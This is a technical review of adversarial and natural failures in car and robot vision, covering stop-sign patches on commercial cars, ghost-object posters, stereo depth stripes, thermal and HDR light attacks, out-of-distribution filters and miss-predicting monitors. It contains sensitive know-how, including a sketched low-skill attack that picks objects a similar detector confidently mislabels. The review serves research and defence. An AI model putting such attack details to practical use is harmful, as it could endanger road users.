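| Car and function | Clean sign displayed | Attacks that hid the sign | Sign still stored after 60 seconds |
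|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop | 3 of 3 runs | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in every run. The other two, RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLOv5, succeeded in every run against the stop-sign function of Car 2. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% on models other than those used to compute the attacks.

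The originally reported transfer rates were also poor predictors of which attacks would work. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8%, and had already fooled one unnamed commercial car, but it failed against all four cars tested here. RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, yet the version computed on Faster R-CNN hid the stop sign from Car 2 every time. A manufacturer therefore can't infer from results on academic detectors whether its own car is safe.

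Three failures in three runs are weak evidence about any one combination, since an attack with a true success rate of 63% would fail three times in a row about once in 20 tries. Across all combinations, the attacks failed in 84 of 90 runs, which is strong evidence that they do not transfer reliably. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is higher than their tests support, because it counts all sales of the five candidate brands. They tested one model from each of four brands, and different models of a brand do not necessarily share a camera system.

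The low speed probably made the sign harder to hide than on a road. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with under four seconds at 30 mph, so its detector has many more chances to find the sign. This matters a great deal if the car remembers a sign after detecting it.

### How long a car keeps a sign

To test whether the cars keep a sign stored after it disappears, the researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the spot where the sign had stood. In every run, Cars 2, 3 and 4 still had the sign stored and cleared it only when they passed the place where they had detected it. An ordinary object tracker deletes a lost object within about three seconds, so this is a different mechanism, which Wang, Xie and colleagues call spatial memorisation.

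Storing a sign after a single detection makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. Suppose a camera records n frames on the way to a sign, and attacks succeed or fail independently in each frame. A hiding attack that works in each frame with probability p has to work in all n frames, so it succeeds with probability pⁿ. An appearing attack that works in each frame with probability q has to work only once, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, where (1 − q)ⁿ is the probability that it fails in every frame.

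| Chances to detect the sign | Hiding attack that works 90% of the time | Appearing attack that works 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The hiding attack is nine times as effective as the appearing attack when each frame is judged separately, but the appearing attack is about seven times as likely to succeed over 20 frames.

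The formulas assume that frames are independent, but neighbouring frames show almost the same view. If all 20 frames succeeded or failed together, the probabilities would stay at 0.90 and 0.10. The true values lie somewhere between the first and last rows, depending on how quickly the view changes.

Wang, Xie and colleagues deal with this by counting stretches of road instead of frames. If the car needs a time t to store a sign, travels at speed v and can detect the sign from a distance d, it has m = d/(vt) separate chances. With success rates f₁ to fₘ in the successive stretches, their two measures are

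SysHA = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

for hiding and appearing attacks respectively. At normal speeds, with a storage time of one second, m is between about 2 and 5, as in the middle rows of the table. Memory then matters less than the frame count implies, though still a lot. For attacks that work half the time, five chances give 3% for hiding and 97% for appearing.

One second was the shortest display the researchers tried, but a car might store a sign after a single frame. When they rescored published attacks, they therefore averaged over storage times from 0.05 seconds (one frame at 20 frames a second) to one second. Even with full access to the detector, RP2's success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6% and FTE's from 47.5% to 5.2%. SIB's fell from 87.1% to 45.1%. One weak stretch of the approach is enough to make a hiding attack fail. RP2 hid the sign in nearly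 all frames beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of those between 5 and 10 metres.

SIB also has an appearing version, which worked in about a third as many frames as the hiding version in the full-access test. But on the new measures it scored 87.6%, almost twice the hiding version's 45.1%. On detectors that the attack had not used, the appearing version scored 64.2% and the hiding version 12.4%. These scores are calculated from measurements on academic models, and the tests on real cars covered only hiding attacks, so nobody has confirmed on these four cars that false signs are as easy to plant as the formula predicts.

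Memory cannot fully explain why the hiding attacks failed, since Car 1 resisted all six without showing any sign of it, and the only car that any attack fooled, Car 2, did have it. Differences between these cars' detectors and YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN probably explain much of the failure, though the detectors' makers do not publish their designs.

Remembering a sign until the car passes it also affects errors that occur without an attacker. It helps with natural misses, because a lorry can block the view of a sign for several seconds. But it handles natural false detections badly, because the system can remember a speed-limit sticker on the back of a bus after mistaking it for a road sign in a single frame.

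### From a hidden sign to a missed stop

In the commercial study, a car that displays a stop sign only five metres before the line counts as having resisted the attack, even though at 35 mph it can no longer stop in time. The 2023 study by Wang, Luo and colleagues instead measured whether the car drove over the line.

The researchers printed altered stop signs, set them up beside a real road and filmed them in nine distance ranges between 4 and 45 metres. For each range, they measured how often a detector found the sign. They then ran a driving simulator in which detections of the sign reached a tracker, a planner and a controller at the measured rates, with misses drawn at random. They tested five pairings of an attack with a detector, and each pairing had ten runs at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

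No car ran the stop sign, even though the attacks hid it in up to 71.2% of frames, because they worked mostly when the car was far away. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to brake. In a typical case, SIB on YOLOv3, the detector still found the altered sign 90.4% of the time between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker never lost it.

The 71.2% figure overstates the patch's effect because it is RP2's average on YOLOv2 over all nine ranges. In the five ranges beyond 20 metres, YOLOv2 did not detect a clean stop sign either. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one. The patch reduced detection only in the last ten metres, which is too late to make a car at these speeds run the stop sign.

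Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks with the whole car in mind. They weighted each sign size in the average by how often it appears in the camera's frames. At constant speed a distant sign grows slowly, so the number of frames that show it at a width of s pixels is proportional to 1/s², whereas earlier attacks had treated all sizes as equally common. They also concentrated on the distances at which hiding the sign can still prevent a stop, from the point where the detector could first find the sign down to the braking distance.

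With both changes, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average. For FTE on YOLOv5, it rose from 0% to 100% of runs at 35 mph and to 80% at 30 mph, but reached only 10% at 25 mph, even after further tuning. A slower car can brake later, so the attacker has to keep the sign hidden at close range, where it appears large and is hard to hide.

The finding that the original attacks caused no violations depends on the car's assumed braking and on the target. When the researchers reduced the braking from 6.0 to 3.4 metres per second squared, the original FTE attack at 35 mph caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. An adversarial T-shirt, whose printed pattern hides its wearer from the detector, led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs even without the redesign. With YOLOv5, the car hit the pedestrian in none of the runs at 25 mph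 and 60% of those at 35 mph.

The simulation drew misses at random, which probably understated the attacks' effect, because a real patch causes misses in runs that can make the tracker drop the sign. However, the simulated car had no lasting memory for signs, so the redesigned attacks might be less effective against cars like 2, 3 and 4. Wang, Xie and colleagues left them out of the commercial tests because nobody had shown that they transfer to unfamiliar models. It is still unknown whether an attack designed around braking distance would make a production car run a stop sign.

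### Objects that are not there

An appearing attack makes a vision system detect an object that isn't there, so the attacker doesn't have to touch a real one. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Ben Nassi and colleagues studied images that appear for a split second, such as a pedestrian projected onto the road. A driver-assistance system that relies on a camera can detect the projection as a person.

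A poster on the road works by day and without a projector. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, a paper by Wang, He and colleagues for the 2026 AAAI conference, describes poster attacks on 3D detectors, which use camera images to estimate where objects are around the car. Earlier posters had garish, abstract patterns. The new method, AdvRoad, uses a network trained on more than 2,000 aerial photographs of road surfaces to produce posters that resemble asphalt, then adjusts each poster to the scene.

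In the digital tests, the researchers inserted posters 2 metres wide and 4 metres long into street images, 7 to 10 metres from the car. They counted a test as a success if the detector reported an object within 2 metres of the poster's centre. For comparison, they also inserted a random pattern and an ordinary photograph of a vehicle.

| Detector | Random pattern | Photograph of a vehicle | AdvRoad |
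|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet-R50 | 8.0% | 30.4% | 62.6% |
| BEVDet4D-R50 | 3.4% | 45.1% | 49.1% |
| BEVFormer-R50 | 1.4% | 6.3% | 44.5% |
| BEVFormer-SwinT | 1.5% | 20.9% | 37.3% |

On BEVDet4D-R50, the optimised poster was barely more effective than the photograph. Most of that detector's weakness is that it detects a flat picture of a car as a car, with or without optimisation, so an ordinary advertisement could also fool it. On BEVFormer-R50, the photograph rarely worked, and nearly all of the effect came from the optimisation. The two weaknesses need different remedies, and attack success rates without the photograph as a comparison would not have distinguished them.

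These rates include every detection with a confidence score above 0.1. A car that acts only on scores above 0.3 or 0.6 would report fewer ghosts, and the paper's main results do not indicate how many fewer.

The researchers also printed a poster on cheap banner fabric, filmed it, and ran the footage through a detector they had trained for their own camera. The poster produced a ghost vehicle in 49.4% of frames in sunlight, 40.2% when wrinkled, 28.3% in shade and 19.5% indoors. The attack therefore still works when printed, but its success rate varies more than twofold with lighting.

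No car braked in this study, but a rough calculation suggests that one might. At 36 km/h, a car covers the 3 metres between the farthest and nearest tested positions in 0.3 seconds, or nine frames at 30 frames a second. If each frame had an independent 49.4% chance of a ghost, about 45% of passes would include three detections in a row, which is enough to satisfy the simplest tracking rule. Such runs are probably more common in practice because neighbouring frames resemble each other. A planner might still require more evidence before braking hard.

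Making the poster inconspicuous makes it less effective. The earlier, garish poster fooled BEVDet in 91% of attempts, compared with 62.6% for AdvRoad. But retraining the detector on examples of the earlier poster cut its success rate below 2%, while the same treatment left AdvRoad's at about 20%. AdvRoad can generate a large variety of posters, so a detector trained on some of them may still be fooled by others.

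### Stripes that move an obstacle

An attacker can also leave a real object visible and change its apparent distance. Many robots and some cars measure depth with two cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them. For cameras with focal length f, in pixels, a distance B apart, a shift of s pixels means a depth of

Z = fB/s

With f = 700 and B = 12 cm, an object 10 metres away shifts by 8.4 pixels between the two images. If the object has regular stripes, the software may match a stripe in one image with the wrong, similar-looking stripe in the other. A 4-pixel error changes the shift to 12.4 or 4.4 pixels and the calculated depth to 6.8 or 19.1 metres, so the depth error is much larger when the object appears too far away.

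In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used simple repeating patterns to control this error. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. The weakness also affected a second commercial camera, two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks that estimate depth, and a model that combines stereo images with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Training a network on stereo images evidently doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the correct match and the wrong one look alike.

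In a real driving test, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used automated-driving system. At 30 frames a second, that is 15 frames, more than enough to satisfy a rule requiring three consecutive frames. In simulation, the attack worked at speeds up to 40 km/h. This is stronger evidence of danger than most poster or patch studies provide, because the error made the car brake. In this case, the car braked for an obstacle that seemed too close. An obstacle that seems 20 metres too far away could be more dangerous, because the car might brake too late.

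The University of Florida press release *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test in which the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same failure without an attacker. A manufacturer can therefore look for this failure in ordinary driving records, which would not contain a computed patch that nobody has yet put on a road.

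A general defence is also more attractive because false depths can arise without an attacker. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and proposed using the similarity scores of possible matches to detect and suppress false depths. If two matches score almost equally well, the depth may be wrong, whether or not the pattern was meant as an attack.

### Heat and light aimed at the camera

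Some attacks disrupt how a camera forms an image, before a detector processes it. One target is thermal cameras, which record heat radiation. Cars use them to find pedestrians at night and in fog, when ordinary cameras perform poorly. *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie et al., 2026) identified weaknesses in how thermal cameras set contrast, correct their sensors and focus radiation.

The contrast problem is simple arithmetic. The camera has to fit a wide range of readings into 256 brightness levels. It normally does this in a way that preserves detail, but in scenes with large temperature differences the method can become linear:

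brightness = 255 × (I − I_min)/(I_max − I_min)

where I is the reading at one pixel and the other two values are the lowest and highest readings in the image. Suppose readings run from 0 to 100 and a pedestrian reads 80. The pedestrian's brightness is 204. If a hot object that reads 800 enters the view, the pedestrian's brightness falls to about 26, and the detector may have too little contrast to work with. The hot object can be anywhere in the image.

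Sensor correction causes false objects. The camera updates a correction for each pixel every few minutes. If a hot object is in view during the update and then disappears, the correction leaves a mark in its shape that sometimes lasts for minutes. Reflections inside the lens can also create a second image of a hot object on the opposite side of the picture.

The team drove a car at 40 km/h towards a pedestrian standing beside a heat source. Three detectors missed the pedestrian in all images from one thermal camera, in 93% to 100% of those from another and in 43% to 78% of those from a third. For at least the night-time tests, the researchers had set the first camera so that its contrast method behaved linearly, so its 100% miss rate is a worst case. Such conditions are not rare, however, because with one typical setting, between 19% and 61% of the images in three public collections would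 trigger linear behaviour without any attack.

The sensor correction left false pedestrians in at least 91.8%, 83.6% and 55.1% of images from the three cameras over a 500-metre drive. Reflections were much less practical because they required a heat source within a metre or two of the camera, and even at 2.5 km/h two of the three detectors reported the false pedestrian less than 30% of the time.

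Adding an ordinary camera did not eliminate the errors. The researchers inserted the thermal errors into recorded scenes, left the matching colour images unchanged, and ran two models that use both kinds of image. Marks from the sensor correction still produced false pedestrians in up to 56.4% of images for one model and 69.7% for the other. Designers add a thermal camera for conditions in which the colour image is poor, so there is some reason for a combined model to rely on the thermal image when the two disagree.

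A survey of attacks on thermal sensing, *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), says these false obstacles can trigger emergency braking. That is plausible for a mark that lasts for minutes, since a tracker would accept it. However, the success rates from the road are for detectors running on recorded images, so they don't show whether a car would brake. A proposed change to the contrast method cut the loss in detection performance from 50% to 4%.

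Many ordinary cameras take several exposures in quick succession and merge them to show both bright and dark areas, a technique called high dynamic range (HDR). Merging works if the light stays constant between exposures, so pulsed light can disrupt it. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, aimed a flashing light at eight cameras so that some exposures received more of it than others. In some cameras, the merged picture came out darker than it would have without the light.

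The best part of the experiment is its comparison of timed flashes with steady light and random flashing. On a Wyze security camera, steady light and random flashing made the picture brighter, while timed flashes cut brightness by at least 80% in about a third of frames, relative to either. The timed flashes also made the camera switch on its spotlight or infrared lamp in all 10 trials, and the other lights never did. On an iPhone 16 Pro, timed flashes cut brightness by at least 80% in half of frames relative to steady light, and in a quarter relative to random flashing. Other cameras became brighter or lost contrast only locally. A camera that was not using HDR also darkened noticeably in more than a quarter of frames, so merging exposures doesn't account for the whole effect.

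The researchers then tried the attack on a parked car with OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, placing the light 3 metres in front of the camera. A traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames, but a pedestrian became brighter and stood out more from the background. OpenPilot's screen normally shows a green path, or a red one if something is in the way, but under attack it showed neither. Domeke and colleagues state that this does not establish a failure of detection, planning or control. The system could have lost track of the road, or it could have detected a bad image and stopped showing a path, which would be the right response.

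Distance and daylight severely limit the attack. In simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, and in daylight it stayed below 8% even at the closest settings. A car at 50 km/h covers 10 metres in 0.7 seconds, so a roadside light would have little time to affect it. These limits matter less for a fixed security camera, which an attacker can approach at night.

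## Unfamiliar objects reported as familiar ones

A detector can report a false object simply because its training did not cover what is in the image. In *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) ran Faster R-CNN on a photograph of an elephant. The detector had been trained on only the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, a standard image collection, which include cows but not elephants. It reported a cow with a confidence score of 0.96. Raising the confidence threshold would not have helped much, since a threshold above 0.96 would also remove many real cows.

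### Why the score stays high

Faster R-CNN has no label for "unknown", but it has a "background" class for regions without an object of interest. It learns this class from the unlabelled parts of its training images, such as grass and sky. Some of these parts also contain objects, and *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) points out that training explicitly teaches the detector to treat those objects as background. But no training set can include every kind of object, and a detector that has never seen an elephant has not been trained to reject one.

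According to Dhamija and colleagues, detectors of this type also compare each class score with the threshold separately and ignore whether the background scored higher, because the background often outscores the correct class even on known objects. Wu and colleagues tried the stricter rule of discarding every box whose background score was the highest. On BDD-100K, a large collection of road images, this removed many false boxes and raised precision from 61.3% to 76.2%. It also removed about one in nine of the known objects that the detector had found, which lowered recall from 71.6% to 63.9%.

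Other designs have similar gaps. RetinaNet scores each class independently, so all its scores could be low for an elephant, but nothing in its training ensures this. In early YOLO versions, the objectness score should be high only for known objects, but Dhamija and colleagues found that it was also high for many unknown ones.

Nor do scores have to fall as an input becomes less like the training data. The linear pieces that make up many networks come from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If x is an input and t a growing multiplier, all the inputs tx eventually lie in the same piece, where the class scores are

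G(tx) = tVx + a

with a fixed matrix V and a fixed vector a. The gap between two class scores then changes at a constant rate as t grows. Suppose "cow" leads "horse" by 0.5t and there are no other classes. The probability of "cow" is 1/(1 + e^(−0.5t)), which is 62% at t = 1, 92% at t = 5 and 99.3% at t = 10. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens almost everywhere if the input is far enough away. An extra class can prevent it. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitable one eventually outweighs all the original classes.

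Pixel values have a maximum, however, so a photograph can't be arbitrarily far from the training images. The theorem rules out any general guarantee of low confidence on strange inputs, but the elephant probably scored highly simply because it looks somewhat like a cow.

### Checking each box

The usual remedy is an OoD filter, which gives every box that the detector reports a score g for how unfamiliar its contents look. If g is below a threshold τ, the box keeps its label; otherwise, the filter changes the label to "unknown". A simple version, the k-nearest-neighbours (KNN) filter, stores features from boxes on known objects and measures how far a new box's features are from the closest stored ones.

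Developers normally set the threshold τ so that the filter keeps 95% of the boxes on known objects. They then measure FPR95, the share of boxes on unknown objects that the filter also keeps. A lower FPR95 is better.

Losing 5% of correct boxes is a serious drawback when unfamiliar objects are rare. Wu and colleagues estimate that 10,000 ordinary images from BDD-100K contain 185,945 known objects and 8,129 unfamiliar ones. If the detector found all the known objects, the filter would relabel about 9,300 of them as "unknown", which is more than the total number of unfamiliar objects. The harm depends on how the planner treats "unknown" boxes. If it ignores them, a relabelled pedestrian becomes a miss. If it brakes for them, the pedestrian is safe, but the filter no longer prevents braking for false objects.

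The errors also vary with an object's size and position in the image. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, grouped bounding boxes on road images by size and by whether they touched the edge of the picture. With a single threshold for all groups, a filter rejected none of the known objects in one group and 36.6% in another. It rejected known objects most often in small boxes and boxes at the edge, which could contain distant pedestrians or people just coming into view from the side.

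Their own filter, PLUM, compares each box only with known-object boxes from the same group. If k of n such boxes look at least as unfamiliar as the new one, its rank is

u = (1 + k)/(n + 1)

and the filter rejects it if u is below 0.05. A giraffe that the detector had labelled a horse with a score of 0.96 got a rank of 0.002, while a real horse got 0.92. In every group of road images, PLUM rejected between 2.6% and 5.8% of known objects.

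PLUM also uses features from an earlier layer than many filters do. The last layers of a detector only have to separate the known classes, so they can discard whatever distinguishes a giraffe from a horse. Lee and colleagues compared the layers using AUROC, the probability that the filter rates a random known object as more familiar than a random unknown one, which is 50% for guessing. On PASCAL VOC, the same method scored 93.0% with features from the end of the backbone and 65.0% with features from just before the output.

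PLUM kept 14% to 24% of the boxes on unknown objects when the detector was trained on road images, and 29% to 44% when it was trained on PASCAL VOC. A filter that used only the detector's class probabilities kept 72% to 81%. PLUM is a large improvement, but a system that relies on it will still act on many false boxes.

Another option is to check the label with a model that can recognize many more kinds of object. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) uses SAM3, which finds whatever a text prompt names. If the detector reports a cow, the filter prompts SAM3 with "cow" and accepts the detector's box only if SAM3 finds a cow in roughly the same place. This method beat earlier filters that also need no training for the task. It worked best when the filter required very little overlap between the two detections, but in these tests known and unknown objects never appeared in the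 same picture. If they did, the filter could accept an elephant labelled as a cow because a real cow was beside it.

### Faults in the usual test

Researchers compare most of these filters on one benchmark from 2022. Its "unfamiliar" images come from COCO and from OpenImages, another large photograph collection, and should contain no object of a known class. The benchmark therefore counts every box a detector draws on these images as false, and it counts an error whenever a filter keeps one.

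Wu and colleagues checked the 1,852 images from OpenImages and found that 104 did contain known objects. That is 5.6% of the images, but these objects made up 12.75% of the PASCAL VOC detector's detections and 13.77% of the road detector's. The share is higher because detectors are good at finding the objects they learned. Each time a filter correctly kept a box on a real car, the benchmark recorded a failure. This raised measured FPR95 by 9.85 percentage points for PASCAL VOC and 5.58 for the road images.

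The images used to set the threshold have the opposite fault. An estimated 16.5% of those from BDD-100K and 8.7% of those from PASCAL VOC contain at least one unfamiliar object. If a detector reports 1,000 boxes on such images, 960 might be on known objects and 40 on camels that it labels as something else. A good filter ranks the camels as most suspicious. But the benchmark treats all 1,000 boxes as correct and lets the filter reject only 5% of them, so it rejects the 40 camels and just 10 known objects. With correct labels, it could have rejected 48 known objects as well as the camels. Its threshold would then have been stricter, and it would have caught more unfamiliar objects in other images.

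Both faults make filters look worse than they are, but Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, identified another that hides failures. In up to 59% of the unfamiliar images, the detector reported nothing, so the filter had nothing to judge and the image did not affect its score. If the detector drew no box around a camel in the road, the miss would not count against the detector or the filter.

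When Montoya and colleagues counted the objects themselves, they found that those resembling a known class were more likely to get a box, but also more likely to keep the wrong label. The methods correctly identified about 14% of these objects as unknown. They did so for between 3% and 9% of the least similar objects, mainly because most of those never got a box.

A filter can also do well by recognising which collection a photograph came from. Lee and colleagues tested for this by running PLUM on boxes that contained no object. In most comparisons the result was within six points of the 50% expected from guessing, but for PASCAL VOC against OpenImages it was 73.5%. Some of PLUM's success on that pair must therefore come from differences between the photographs that are unrelated to unfamiliar objects.

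### Training on look-alikes

Wu and colleagues also tried to stop the detector from making false boxes in the first place. They chose objects that resemble the known classes without belonging to them, and collected about 2,000 images of these from Caltech 256, an older photograph collection. They then continued training the detector for 20 more passes through the data on a mixture of these images and its original ones, treating every look-alike as background. The classification loss was

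L = L(original images) + λ · L(look-alikes)

where λ sets how much the look-alikes count. The method resembles adversarial training, except that it uses whole unfamiliar objects instead of computed pixel changes.

For testing, they built two cleaner sets of 1,000 images each from OpenImages. The near-OoD set contains objects similar to the known classes, and the far-OoD set contains very different objects or none at all. Every box is an error, so the ideal count is zero. These are the counts for three detectors trained on BDD-100K, with and without a KNN filter:

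| Detector | Test images | Original | With filter | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | Near | 701 | 363 | 133 | 80 |
| YOLOv10 | Far | 666 | 371 | 85 | 47 |
| Faster R-CNN | Near | 2,576 | 1,302 | 394 | 207 |
| Faster R-CNN | Far | 1,634 | 813 | 242 | 167 |
| RT-DETR | Near | 3,145 | 1,952 | 967 | 525 |
| RT-DETR | Far | 1,220 | 708 | 426 | 240 |

In every row, fine-tuning removed more false boxes than the filter did. Together they cut YOLOv10's errors on the two sets by 91%, from 1,367 to 127. The filter removed 48% of the original model's near-OoD boxes and 40% of those that remained after fine-tuning, so the two methods largely catch different errors.

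The gains were smaller for some detectors trained on PASCAL VOC. Faster R-CNN's near-OoD errors fell by 67%, from 2,150 to 710. PASCAL VOC includes several animals and household objects, which have many more look-alikes than buses and traffic lights do.

Fine-tuning reduced YOLOv10's ordinary accuracy by about one percentage point of mean average precision. The loss may be larger at a fixed confidence threshold. Fine-tuning also lowered the model's average confidence on near-OoD images from 0.46 to 0.29. If it lowered the scores of real pedestrians too, some of them would fall below the 0.25 threshold with little effect on mean average precision. Recall can fall much more than mean average precision. On road images, the stricter background rule for Faster R-CNN reduced recall by 7.7 points but mean average precision by only 1.2. A manufacturer would therefore need to measure recall at the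 threshold its cars use.

Fine-tuning can also reduce a specific error found after deployment. The road detector often labelled horses as pedestrians, so Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100 images of horses and tested it on 900 others. False pedestrian detections fell from over 1,000 to about 300. In a separate test, fine-tuning on 64 images reduced the total number of false boxes on horses by more than 60%, and fine-tuning on 200 images reduced it by more than 80%.

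For a car, however, this correction could be worse than the error. A car that mistakes a horse for a pedestrian will brake, as it should. A detector that has learned to treat horses as background may report nothing, and the car will then hit the horse unless another sensor finds it. The count of false boxes falls either way, because the test does not distinguish a harmless false detection from a useful one with the wrong label. Look-alike training suits a security camera better, because a false "person" may trigger an alarm and a missed horse does not cause a collision.

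On PASCAL VOC classes, even the fine-tuned detector with a filter labelled a white tiger cub as a cat, an offshore drilling platform as a boat and a sculpture of a bear in clothes as a person. Such errors would rarely happen by accident on a street, but an attacker could deliberately put such a sculpture there.

Wu and colleagues warn of a perturbation-free attack but did not test it. The attack would not need much skill. An attacker could download a detector similar to the target, run it on photographs until it confidently mislabelled an unfamiliar object, and then place that object in front of the target's camera. Defences that look for altered pixels would not detect this. The best version of YOLOv10 still produced 80 false boxes on 1,000 near-OoD images, and the attacker needs only one object that also fools the target. A solid object would probably keep its effect over many distances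 and angles, whereas a printed patch needs special optimisation to do so.

A car should stop for an object in its lane whatever the object's label. The attack would therefore cause needless braking only if the attacker put the object somewhere harmless, such as on the pavement, and the car expected it to move into the lane.

### Photographs that fool detectors unaltered

Some researchers have collected photographs this way, by searching for those that a model gets wrong. For *Natural Adversarial Objects*, Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) ran the detector EfficientDet-D7 on the training images of OpenImages, about 1.9 million photographs. They kept 43,860 in which it made a false detection or gave a wrong label with a score above 0.8. Annotators then removed images with incorrect reference labels and images in which the object was blurred, partly hidden or only depicted. This left 7,934 photographs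 in which a person could easily identify the object.

Nobody altered these photographs, but the researchers selected them because a model failed on them, so they fall between attacks and accidents. They show that a model can make confident errors on clear pictures, but the failure rate on them is high because of how they were selected. The search kept about one photograph in 240, which is a more useful figure for estimating risk. At that rate, an attacker with a similar detector and a large picture collection would not have to search for long. The rate on a road could be very different, because street images are less varied than photographs from the internet.

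Lau and colleagues tested object detectors on images that EfficientDet-D7 had gotten wrong. EfficientDet-D7's mean average precision fell by 74.5%, from 53.4 on ordinary COCO images to 13.6. That of Faster R-CNN, an older detector, fell by 36.3%, from 21.2 to 13.5. Lau and colleagues conclude that newer detectors are no more robust, but their choice of images makes the comparison unfair to EfficientDet-D7. When they ignored false boxes on objects outside the COCO classes, EfficientDet-D7 scored 26.6 and Faster R-CNN 22.8. Faster R-CNN's entire loss therefore came from unfamiliar objects, while EfficientDet-D7 also struggled with unusual examples of familiar classes.

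The detector labelled a shark as an aeroplane, a coin as a clock and a moth as an umbrella. Many of these errors have an understandable cause. COCO has no fish class and so contains few underwater pictures, which gives a detector little chance to learn that a grey shape with fins may not be an aeroplane. When the researchers swapped patches inside the box until the outline was barely recognisable, the detector still labelled the shark as an aeroplane. Giving objects a new background, such as a forest or a road, also hardly changed the scores. The detectors apparently relied on texture and small parts inside the box.

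Wu and colleagues found that the surroundings had more influence. In pictures where YOLOv10 reported a bird that was not there, its features were often strongest on trees and grass. It also labelled a monkey sitting on grass as a bird. Both results can be right if either feathers or foliage is enough to suggest a bird. Changing the background would then have little effect on the detection of a convincing bird, but foliage could still produce a false detection. Lau and colleagues' method is stronger because they changed the images and measured the effect, whereas Wu and colleagues mapped where features were strong, which does not prove that those features caused the error.

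Classifiers rely on surroundings too. *NatADiff* (2025) finds that snowbanks contributed to a standard classifier mistaking a school bus beside them for a snowplough. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested several error-detection methods on two collections of unaltered photographs that fool classifiers, and all performed far worse than usual. A method's average score is therefore a poor guide to how it would do against someone who selects the hardest objects.

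### Objects without a box

An OoD filter can only relabel or remove boxes, so it can't recover a pedestrian the detector missed, and making it stricter adds misses. A monitor meant to catch misses has to evaluate the whole image.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built one that predicts whether the detector YOLOv8 has missed a person. It combines the detector's internal features with a description of the image from DINO, a general-purpose vision network that learned from unlabelled pictures. The monitor turns the two sources into two lists of 64 numbers, e₁ and e₂, and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

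s = (e₁ · e₂)/(‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖)

Training raises s for images in which the detector found everyone and lowers it for images in which it missed at least one person. The monitor rejects any image with s below a threshold. The researchers set this threshold so that the monitor would wrongly reject 5% of the images in which the detector found everyone. They used the same threshold for every kind of image and measured the share of people that YOLOv8 found.

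| Test images | Recall on all images | Recall on accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary COCO photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Average of six unfamiliar kinds of image | 29.1% | 34.2% |

The monitor raises recall by rejecting difficult images, not by helping the detector find more people. A car can't skip a difficult stretch of road, so rejecting an image helps only if the car can then do something safe, such as slow down. In the images the monitor accepted, the detector still missed 15.5% of people without a warning.

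In rain, snow and fog, the monitor reduced the share of missed people by only 16%, compared with 57% on ordinary photographs. The six unfamiliar kinds of image also include cartoons, sketches and tattoos, which have little relevance to driving. The paper's conclusion gives a recall of 85% for new kinds of image as well, but the measured average is 34.2%.

The detector's own features evidently contain information about what it has missed. Part of the improvement could come from recognising crowds, since the detector is likely to miss at least one person in a picture of 30, but this probably doesn't explain most of it. A network trained with the same labels on DINO's description alone, which should also reflect crowding, reached only 69.1% on ordinary photographs.

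Predicting misses on real roads appears harder. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitored a lidar-based detector in recorded drives. It counted a frame as an error if the detector missed any road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. The detector's highest confidence score in a frame identified these errors less well than guessing would, with an AUROC of 43.6%. Frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, so at least one of them usually gets a high score.

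TRIM instead uses simple statistics of the detector's internal features over four frames. It reached 70.4%, compared with 68.6% on single frames. When set to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, it also raised false alarms on 75.9% of the frames without one. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which studies aircraft landing by camera, calls this kind of loss the availability cost of a monitor.

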